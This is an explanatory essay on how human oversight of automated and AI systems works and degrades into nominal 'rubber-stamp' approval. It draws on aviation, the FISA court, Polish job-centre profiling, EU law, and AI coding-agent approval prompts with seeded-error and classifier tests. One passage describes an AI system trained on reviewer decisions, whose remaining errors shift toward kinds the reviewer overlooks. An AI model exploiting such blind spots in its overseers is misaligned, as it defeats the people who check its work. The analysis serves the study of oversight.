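# Human oversight between full review and full autonomy, and how it becomes nominal approval

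## The four forms of oversight between full review and full autonomy

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and stop, correct or undo it when it goes wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it as having at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An item is a single output or action that this person oversees and that can be sound or unsound on its own, such as a payment, a change to a program's code, a decision on an insurance claim or the reading of an X-ray.

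In full review, a competent person examines every item closely enough to find its errors before the item takes effect. In full autonomy, no person examines the system's actions, before or after. Pure cases of either are hard to find. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on how pilots and automatic systems share the work of flying, observed that no aircraft of the day could operate entirely at either extreme. A pilot flying by hand might still rely on devices that steadied the aircraft, and a remotely piloted vehicle still had a human controller.

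Four lighter forms of oversight lie between full review and full autonomy. Under item-by-item approval, a person must approve each item before it takes effect, no matter how closely they examined it. For example, a programmer may confirm each command before a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) runs it. Under exception-only review, a rule or model picks the items a person sees, and the rest take effect unseen, as when a bank sends a clerk only the payments above a certain sum. In a sampled audit, a person examines a share of the items, chosen at random or by plan, usually after they take effect. In after-the-fact monitoring, people or software watch records and outcomes for signs of trouble after items take effect.

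### Who chooses, when the person acts, and what silence does

The four forms can be distinguished by how they select the items a person sees. Under item-by-item approval, a person reviews every item. In exception-only review, a rule or model selects the items, so a person never sees an error that the rule or model fails to recognise. A sampled audit selects items at random or according to a plan, so even an ordinary-looking item can be examined. After-the-fact monitoring may not select individual items at all. Instead, people investigate when complaints rise or they find an odd pattern in the logs.

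Timing matters just as much. A person who acts before an item takes effect can prevent the harm, while one who acts afterwards can reverse the item, if it is reversible, and change what the system does next. For this reason, EDPS treats oversight during operation as the most consequential kind. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, that when an output takes effect without a person seeing it first, oversight depends more on monitoring and on the system's ability to abstain when it is uncertain.

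The forms also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under item-by-item approval, items pile up when the reviewer is absent, and somebody soon complains. When an auditor is absent, every item stands, and months may pass before anyone notices. In exception-only review, flagged items usually wait for an answer, though some designs release them after a time limit, and all other items go through. Blocking items until someone approves them is the best protection against an absent reviewer, but it also pressures a reviewer who is present to approve quickly, since every pause holds up someone's work.

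| Form | Who chooses the items a person sees | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Nobody: the person sees all of them | Before | The item waits |
| Item-by-item approval | Nobody: the person sees all of them | Before | The item waits |
| Exception-only review | A rule or model | Usually before, for flagged items | Flagged items wait or time out; the rest take effect |
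| Sampled audit | Chance or a plan | Usually after | The item stands |
| After-the-fact monitoring | Alarms, complaints and trends, if anything | After | The item stands, and so do the ones that follow |
| Full autonomy | No person sees any | Never | The item stands |

Full review and item-by-item approval have identical entries in every column. They differ only in how closely the reviewer examines each item, which a written procedure does not show. An organisation can therefore intend to have full review, write down the correct steps, and end up with nominal approval, in which the reviewer would have approved the item whether or not it was sound.

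### The older vocabulary

Much of the writing on oversight uses other terms, which do not match these four forms exactly. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report against autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The report also treated a supervised weapon as effectively out of the loop if the supervision was very limited. Its footnote on this point cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement".

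The US Defense Department had its own terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched "on the loop" to the department's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and pointed out that the department's wider term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. A system that a policy calls "autonomous" may therefore still have a human supervising it.

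People who study language models use "on the loop" more loosely. Chaturvedi and colleagues use "human in the loop" for a reviewer who checks each output and "human on the loop" for a supervisor who oversees aggregate behaviour. Unlike the weapon operator, who can stop a particular shot, this supervisor may never look at a particular output, which makes the role much closer to after-the-fact monitoring. "In the loop" covers both full review and item-by-item approval, so Chaturvedi and colleagues use two more terms, substantive and ceremonial review, to distinguish them by depth. Neither loop term obviously covers a filter or a random sample.

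Aviation supplied a more exact pair of terms, management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, as Billings defined it, the automation works towards goals it has been given but needs the pilot's consent before each phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The first example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems of the time could fly an entire route this way, and pilots intervened mainly when air traffic control changed the cleared path.

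Consent corresponds to item-by-item approval. Billings thought its advantage was that it kept pilots aware of what the system was about to do, but he insisted that the consent be informed and called for research on how to stop it "becoming perfunctory". Management by exception is easy to confuse with exception-only review, but Billings's pilot can see the whole flight and object to any part of it. In exception-only review, a filter removes most items before the reviewer can see them or object.

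Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the best-known scale of automation more than a decade before Billings's report. Their study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of sharing a decision with a computer. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the condensed version that most later authors use. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, which is management by exception. At level 7 it acts and then must inform the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at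 level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale is well known but fits this subject imperfectly. Johnson and colleagues report that its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". It has one level for approving an action and another for vetoing one, but oversight of an AI system usually concerns a stream of actions, of which a person may see all, some or none. Exception-only review combines roughly level 5 for the flagged items with roughly level 7 or above for the others, and no level describes a sampled audit.

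Johnson and colleagues also dispute that the levels form a true ranking. Fetching options for a person seems a lesser task for a computer than selecting one, but if the computer can filter the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is far from clear who holds the power. The same doubt applies to any queue of exceptions that a model assembles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly addressed this problem by applying levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A claims department might automate the first three almost completely and keep a human signature on the last. In a remark that Johnson and colleagues quote, Sheridan later said that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

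### One thousand items and one reviewer

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items a day, of which 10 are seriously wrong, and nobody knows in advance which 10. One reviewer has 480 minutes, an eight-hour day without breaks.

If a proper examination takes 5 minutes, full review takes 5,000 minutes, a full working day for 10.4 people. The organisation would need eleven reviewers, and it has one. If that reviewer approves each item individually and loses no time between items, they have 28.8 seconds for each, less than a tenth of the time a proper examination takes.

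With a 5 percent exception queue, the reviewer sees 50 items and has 9.6 minutes for each, nearly twice what full review requires, but the other 950 take effect unseen. A good filter may put most of the 10 bad items in the queue, but a filter that cannot detect the kind of error in question may put none there. A 5 percent random sample allows the same time per item and leaves as many items unseen, and it contains an average of 0.5 bad items. Under after-the-fact monitoring, the reviewer does not need to open any items routinely and can spend the 480 minutes on logs, complaints and results, but by then all 1,000 items have taken effect.

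Cost is the most obvious reason organisations accept these gaps. Ten more salaries may exceed what the AI system saves. Higher volume makes the problem worse, because increasing software's output costs far less than adding staff. At 10,000 items a day, full review would take 105 people, and a lone approver would have under 3 seconds per item. An audit of 50 items would still take one person one day.

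Speed is a separate pressure, and spending more on reviewers does not always relieve it, because some decisions must be made in less time than a person needs to read the question. Human Rights Watch says that many countries use defences programmed to respond automatically to incoming munitions, and it lists lower manpower and faster response among the reasons militaries value such weapons. Delays are less serious in an office, but an item near the end of the day's queue still waits hours for half a minute of review.

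Lighter oversight can also be justified on grounds of quality. Automation allowed airlines to fly complex aircraft with a crew of two instead of three. Billings credited it with gains in safety, reliability and productivity, but warned that it could sharply reduce the pilot's involvement in the flight. EDPS rejects the assumption that a human and a machine together always do better than either alone, citing a warning from Crootof and colleagues that a poorly designed combination can join human slowness and bias to the inflexibility of an algorithm. Spending nine minutes on each of 50 well-chosen items may stop more errors than spending 29 seconds on each of 1,000, depending on the rates involved.

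### Error rate, catch rate, decay and shift

The error rate is the share of items that should not be approved, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The catch rate is the share of these bad items that the reviewer stops. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed items that the reviewer approves. If a reviewer sees all 1,000 items and rejects 20, 7 bad and 13 good, the catch rate is 70 percent, the approval rate is 98 percent, and 3 bad items take effect.

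When a reviewer sees only some of the items, a catch rate needs to specify whether it is a share of the bad items the reviewer saw or of all the bad items. Suppose a filter sends 6 of 10 bad items to the exception queue and the reviewer stops 5. The reviewer has caught 83 percent of the bad items they saw, but the whole process has caught only half. In an audit that samples items after they have taken effect, "catching" a bad item can only mean finding it, because it is too late to stop it.

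Any system that records decisions can calculate an approval rate, but a catch rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which items were bad. One method is to plant known bad items, called seeded errors, among the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops.

Oversight can weaken over time through decay or shift. Decay is a fall in the catch rate while the form of oversight stays the same. If a reviewer who must approve every item stops 7 of the 10 bad items a day in January but only 4 in June, the oversight has decayed. Shift is a change to a lighter form of oversight, such as when a manager decides that from June the reviewer will see only a queue of 5 percent of the items. A shift can also happen without a formal decision. A programmer who clicks once to tell a coding agent to stop asking about one class of command has moved from item-by-item approval to exception-only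 review. After a shift, the reviewer's catch rate on the remaining items may rise, because each item gets more time.

Scrutiny can also be low from the start, which is different from both decay and shift. A reviewer with 29 seconds an item may have stopped 4 bad items in 10 on the first day and every day since. Billings worried about decay, with consent becoming perfunctory, whereas Thurnher's rubber stamp could exist from the day a weapon enters service. To establish decay, an investigator needs at least two measurements of the catch rate, taken at different times under the same form of oversight and on errors of similar difficulty. A catch rate of 40 percent in June, with no figure for January, is equally consistent with a reviewer who has grown careless and with one who never had enough time.

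## What makes an approval nominal, and what an approval rate can show

An approval is nominal if the reviewer would have given it whether or not the item was sound. For example, a clerk's approval of a correct payment is nominal if the clerk would also have approved the payment with the wrong amount. The time a reviewer takes and the number of items they refuse do not determine whether an approval is nominal.

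Nobody can tell from a single approval whether the reviewer would have refused a bad item, so a test has to use the reviewer's record over many items. If they refuse bad items no more often than good ones, their approvals are nominal. Most reviewers do better than this without being perfect, and the same person may catch one kind of error well and another badly. For example, a reviewer may stop every payment with a misspelt name but none with a forged invoice. Their approval is then good evidence that the name is spelt correctly, but it is nominal as a check for forgery.

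The time a reviewer takes does not by itself show whether an approval is nominal. An experienced reviewer can recognise some errors in a second or two, and a slower one can look at a screen for ten minutes without checking anything. Very short times still justify suspicion, because a decision cannot depend on text the reviewer had no time to read.

A mistaken approval is a different kind of failure from a nominal one, which leaves the item exactly as likely to be bad as it was before. A reviewer who stops 9 of every 10 bad items approves the tenth by mistake, but an item they approve is still much less likely to be bad than an unreviewed one.

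A reviewer with no power to refuse may examine items carefully and still stop nothing. EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A powerless reviewer's signature is worth no more than a careless reviewer's, but more time and training help only the careless reviewer, while the powerless one needs authority. Some reviewers have formal authority but are afraid to use it. EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

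### Four reviewers with the same approval rate

Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Out of *N* items, *N·p* are bad, and the reviewer refuses *N·p·d* of them. The other *N·(1 − p)* are good, and the reviewer refuses *N·(1 − p)·f* of those. Adding the two kinds of refusal, dividing by *N* and subtracting the result from 1 gives

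approval rate = 1 − [*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different reviewers can produce the same rate. For example, a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) who faces 3 percent bad items approves 97 percent, a rate that also appears in the records of AI coding agents. A reviewer who refuses 3 percent of items at random without opening them (*d* = *f* = 0.03) approves 97 percent too. The table adds two more reviewers who each approve 970 items in 1,000.

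| Reviewer | Bad items among 1,000 | Catch rate | Good items refused | Bad items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 3% | 29.1 (on average) | 29.1 (on average) |
| Refuses only bad items, but misses most of them | 100 | 30% | 0 | 70 |
| Stops most bad items and refuses some good ones | 10 | 70% | 23 | 3 |

If the error rate *p* is known from another source, an approval rate puts a limit on how many bad items the reviewer can have caught. They cannot have caught more bad items than they refused in total, so the catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) ÷ *p*. If 10 percent of the items are bad and the reviewer approves 97 percent, they catch at most 30 percent of the bad ones. An approval rate can therefore prove that review is failing but not that it is working, since the refused items may all have been good.

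The formula can also be written as 1 − *f* − *p·(d − f)*. For a nominal reviewer, *d* equals *f*, so the last term is zero and the approval rate does not depend on the error rate. If an update raises the error rate from 3 to 13 percent, a perfect reviewer's approval rate falls from 97 to 87 percent, while the random refuser's stays at 97. If managers later learn that a fault was present during a week when the approval rate did not change, they have good evidence that the review was nominal for that fault.

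The difference *d − f* is a natural measure of how much a review depends on the items. Medicine uses the same quantity, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer, 0 for a nominal one, and negative for a reviewer who refuses good items more often than bad ones.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) draw the same conclusion without the algebra in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a paper on failures that ordinary AI safety tests overlook. They write that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the reason may be either a strong model or "ceremonial review", and that nobody should conflate the two.

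### Measurements that can tell them apart

An investigator can measure the catch rate directly by planting seeded errors among the real items. These must resemble the errors the system makes, the reviewer must be unable to recognise them as seeds, and somebody must withdraw any approved ones before they take effect. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but has no practical capacity for independent judgment. Their indicators of it are the detection rate of seeded errors, the average review time, and the rates at which reviewers override or escalate recommendations.

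A small number of seeds gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer stops 10 of 20, the best estimate is 50 percent, but anything from about 30 to 70 percent is plausible. A reviewer who stops none of 20 might still have a true catch rate of up to about 14 percent. To show that approvals are nominal, the investigator also needs *f*, and so must include items known to be good. A reviewer who refuses 60 percent of the bad seeds isn't telling bad items from good ones if they also refuse 60 percent of the good items.

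Once an investigator has measured *d* and *f*, the ordinary approval rate becomes informative, because only one unknown is left:

*p* = (1 − approval rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

If a reviewer approves 97 percent of all items, refuses 60 percent of the bad ones and refuses 1 percent of the good ones, about 3.4 percent of the incoming items are bad. The calculation divides by the difference between the two refusal rates. A nominal reviewer refuses good and bad items at the same rate, so the difference is zero and the approval rate can't be used to estimate how many items are bad.

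Independent re-review uses real items instead of planted ones. A second competent person examines a random sample of decisions in full, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose the first reviewer approved 970 items and refused 30. The second person checks 200 of the approved items and finds 6 bad, which suggests about 29 among all 970. They then check the 30 refusals and find that only one was justified. The first reviewer has stopped about 1 bad item in 30, which is about what refusing items at random would achieve. The second person also makes mistakes, however. If both reviewers overlook the same kind of error, those errors aren't counted, and the catch rate looks better than it is.

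Outcomes can show whether approvals were correct without relying on another person's judgment of the item. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. The evaluators could measure this because each match either was or was not the wanted person. Outcomes are harder to observe in other fields. A rejected job applicant never gets the chance to show that the rejection was wrong, and a bad loan may take years to default. The cleanest test is to choose at random which items are reviewed and which skip review, then compare the harm in the two groups, but few organisations will deliberately skip a safeguard to find out how much harm it prevents.

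### A reviewer who deters

Suppose the people who submit items know a strict reviewer will read them, so they correct their errors beforehand. Almost all the items the reviewer sees are then sound, and the reviewer approves almost all of them. The approval rate is about as high as it would be if the reviewer approved items without reading them, even though the review may be why so few contain errors.

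These approvals are not nominal if the reviewer would still stop a bad item, which can be tested by seeding an error. If the reviewer stopped reading years ago and the submitters have not noticed, the approvals are nominal, but the review still deters bad submissions until someone submits a bad item and learns that nothing happens. An organisation deciding whether it could do without the reviewer therefore has to assess deterrence separately from whether the approvals are nominal.

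This kind of deterrence works only if the submitter cares about refusal. An AI system trained on the reviewer's decisions may produce a similar pattern for another reason. It makes fewer of the errors that the reviewer recognises, so a growing share of its remaining errors are of kinds that the reviewer overlooks. The approval rate rises while the reviewer catches a smaller share of the remaining errors.

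### The court that changes what it approves

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government applications for electronic surveillance and searches to gather foreign intelligence. Press reports often put its approval rate at over 99 percent, and critics have called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Walton (2013), replied in letters to Senate leaders that the figure covered only final applications.

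Most of the review happens before the government submits a final application. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days in advance. A lawyer on the court's staff examines it, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The staff lawyer then passes the judge's preliminary view on to the government, which may add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing or drop the matter. By the time the government submits a final application, it usually knows that the judge is prepared to sign.

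By Walton's count, 24.4 percent of matters from July to September 2013 involved substantive changes that resulted from the court's inquiries or actions. The count excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgment call.

Later figures show how much the result depends on what is counted. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified the orders in 8. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes its own annual count, which also includes proposed applications that the government abandoned after learning the court would not grant them, and changes the court obtained before the final version. The following figures use this method and cover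 applications for electronic surveillance, physical search or both.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Undecided at year's end | 1 | 0 |

The Justice Department reports that the court approved every request for electronic surveillance in 2025, while the Administrative Office reports that it granted 61 percent of applications as the government had proposed them. Both counts are correct, but the second is more useful for judging whether approval is nominal because it compares the court's decisions with what the government originally asked for. Likewise, if a programmer sends a coding agent's change back twice and accepts the third version, a log of final decisions shows one approval and no refusals.

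The larger numbers are still not a catch rate. The Administrative Office counts a modification if the court imposed a new reporting requirement, redefined a target, changed the rules for handling the information collected or shortened the surveillance. Some of these changes may protect people from serious intrusion, while others may be routine. The count also leaves out cases where the court's questions led the government to add facts to an application without changing the proposed order, so it understates the court's influence in that respect. Nobody outside the process knows how many applications deserved refusal. The share granted as proposed fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025, which might mean the court became stricter or the applications got worse.

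A change in how denials are counted can look like a change in the court's behavior. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with a combined 21 in the roughly 40 years before. Part of this increase may have come from the newer method, which counts withdrawn applications as denials.

In *Two FISA Data Questions for Joel Brenner*, the law professor Steve Vladeck (2013) acknowledged that the 2013 letter contained significant data on the court's dealings with the government. But he told the magazine CIO that the data alone was "practically useless" without a better idea of the court's objections, and he doubted that they were as forceful as people might like. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, pointed out that the letter could also support a charge that the court worked "hand in glove" with government lawyers, since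 the court's staff met them as often as two or three times a week, though Walton had added that in other periods they met only once or twice a month. Frequent contact could help the court get better applications, but it could also teach the lawyers the least they need to write to get one approved.

The court requires changes in a quarter to a third of cases, which shows that it reads the applications rather than signing whatever it receives. Establishing whether it also stops the applications it should stop would take a re-review of the underlying files.

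### The counsellors who could say no

In 2014 Poland introduced a computer tool that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The tool scored the answers to 24 questions, 8 of them from existing records and the rest from an interview with a job centre counsellor. About a third of unemployed people received the third profile, which excluded them from most employment programmes, and they had no right of appeal. The counsellor could change the tool's result.

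Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, an approval rate of 99.4 percent. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew about the option and could use it.

The design of the tool made agreement much easier than disagreement. A counsellor who accepted the profile had nothing more to do, but one who changed it had to write a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned that it registered all such changes. Counsellors also had little time, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. In December of that year the average interview took 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 some 69 percent of interviews took 4 minutes or less. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, found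 that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped the counsellors' oversight, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to over-rely on computers.

These figures suggest that scrutiny was low from the start. They do not show that it declined, even though the interview times seem to shrink, because an average for one month and a share for the following year are different statistics, and neither measures the share of errors that reviewers caught.

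However, the counsellors influenced the result before the computer produced it, because they chose which of the fixed answers to enter. "Homeless" was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor would enter "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought the underlying problem was. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe counsellors who made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, others used it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

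A counsellor who steers the answers towards the profile they prefer has no need to override it afterwards, so the 0.58 percent understates how much human judgment went into the profiles. That judgment did not necessarily correct errors. A counsellor who skipped questions because they thought they knew the answers may have introduced new errors, which the unemployed person could not correct without seeing the form. The approvals were probably nominal for clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, but for the others the approval rate did not measure the judgment they had already used when filling in the answers.

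### What the law requires of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green points out that if "solely" is read literally, any human involvement, however superficial, takes the decision outside the rule. An organisation may even add nominal human approval for that purpose. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidance requiring human oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

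In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for people's ability to repay and argued that it made no decisions, since banks decided whether to lend. Under the ruling, the score still counts as a decision when a person at the bank signs off, if the score determines the outcome in practice.

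The SCHUFA test concerns how much the outcome depends on the machine, not whether the approval depends on the item's soundness. Careful and careless lenders alike would nearly always follow a highly accurate score. Green notes that several guidance documents treat decisions as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Given the formula for the approval rate, this is a poor test. It penalises a competent reviewer of an accurate system, and a reviewer can pass it by refusing a few items at random. A high rate of agreement is more defensible as a reason to investigate further. The EDPS recommends that an organisation whose operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the decisions are automated and apply effective oversight accordingly.

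The UK GDPR now refers explicitly to the quality of human involvement. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It contrasts this with simply applying the system's result without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate.

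The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on automated recruitment, illustrates this with a manager who receives a red, amber or green score for each candidate. Although trained to review every score, the manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions. The same reviewer's approval may thus be nominal for some candidates and not for others.

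Most employers the ICO spoke to believed they were using decision support, mainly because managers reviewed the scores, but the evidence suggested that the decisions were automated. The ICO now expects employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about a candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Designing the scoring model does not count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

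Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

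All these tests mainly assess whether the reviewer had authority, competence, information and a chance to intervene. A reviewer who lacks these will almost certainly give nominal approvals. But the Polish counsellors could alter every profile, and a reviewer can have all four and still miss most errors. None of the rules sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure one.

### Green's critique and the reply to it

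Green considers this omission fatal. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful involvement. He thinks the evidence supports none of these approaches. People follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. More disagreement doesn't solve the problem either. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. A reviewer may therefore refuse many recommendations and still have a *d − f* of zero or less.

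Green argues that this leads to a second, more troubling problem. A government can answer suspicions that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by promising that a human will make the final decision. If that human cannot correct the algorithm, the promise overcomes the objection without fixing the problem, and the government adopts a system it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When harm follows, the person who made the final decision gets the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

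Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's accuracy and due process, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the concern the court claimed to have settled.

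He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they use it.

The reply to Green is that people oversee algorithms badly under typical conditions, but those conditions can change. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. EDPS shares much of his scepticism about common assumptions but maintains that oversight can be meaningful and effective if organisations structure it carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test "reviewing power" explicitly rather than just claim that a human is in the loop. Organisations would set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, give reviewers the primary evidence, protect those who object, and check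 whether reviewers can change outcomes.

This reply is persuasive against the claim that human oversight cannot work, but it leaves most of Green's policy argument intact. If oversight sometimes works and often does not, a government that cites it as a safeguard should show that it works in the case at hand, as Green proposes. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what such a test would show. One Allegheny study is encouraging, but it is weak support for a general rule when so much of the other evidence is discouraging.

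Measurement also does not address some of Green's objections. A seeded error tests whether a reviewer notices an algorithm's wrong output, but it cannot help if the algorithm was built to answer the wrong question or omits a factor that should affect the decision. Even if Wisconsin measured precisely how often its judges recognise a mistaken COMPAS score, it would still have to decide whether a prediction of reoffending should lengthen anyone's sentence.

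## Item-by-item approval: what the records of AI coding agents show

Programmers who work with AI coding agents practise item-by-item approval all day, and the companies that make the agents can count the programmers' answers. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default for most subscribers until August 2026. In this mode, the user describes a task and the agent starts on it, reading files as needed. Before it runs a command or changes a file, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind.

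According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from approval prompts, often in the middle of a project. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts. One complained that they defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

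An approval prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of coding agents and the files they work on, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Unless they open the script, their approval is only a nominal check on that code, however long they look at the prompt.

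### Approval rates of 93 and 97 percent

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the acceptance rate was 97 percent.

Neither figure measures how well users review commands. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than refusals, so the approval rate could be the same whether users catch all of them or none.

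The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also weak evidence of decay. Anthropic published two overall averages, which don't show how individual users changed over time. Between March and August it released new models, which may have proposed fewer bad commands. It also offered users an automated check in place of the prompts, so the people still answering prompts in August may have differed from those answering them in March.

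Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users are therefore willing to refuse the agent. But plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. The gap is consistent with careless review of commands but does not show how common it is.

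### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by planting an error. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

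The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts commands into allowed and blocked) takes the person's place. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, they would together have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

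Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Testers late in a session caught less than a third as many dangerous commands as those early on, but most of the failure was present from the start. Out of 100 dangerous commands, testers missed about 83 early in a session and about 95 late in it. Even if the whole difference is due to decay, it accounts for only 12 of the 95 late misses. With a measure that kept them as alert as they were at the beginning, testers would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

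Anthropic does not report what share of harmless commands the testers refused. If it was about 3 percent, as among ordinary users, the testers refused harmful commands about 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones overall, but only 2 points more often late in a session. That late difference is close to zero, the difference expected from a nominal reviewer.

### How far the result applies to real work

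The testers lost nothing if a command wiped the test environment, whereas a programmer might lose a week of work or a customer's data. Some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, because that was the quickest way to finish a paid task. This would make the measured catch rate lower than the rate in real work.

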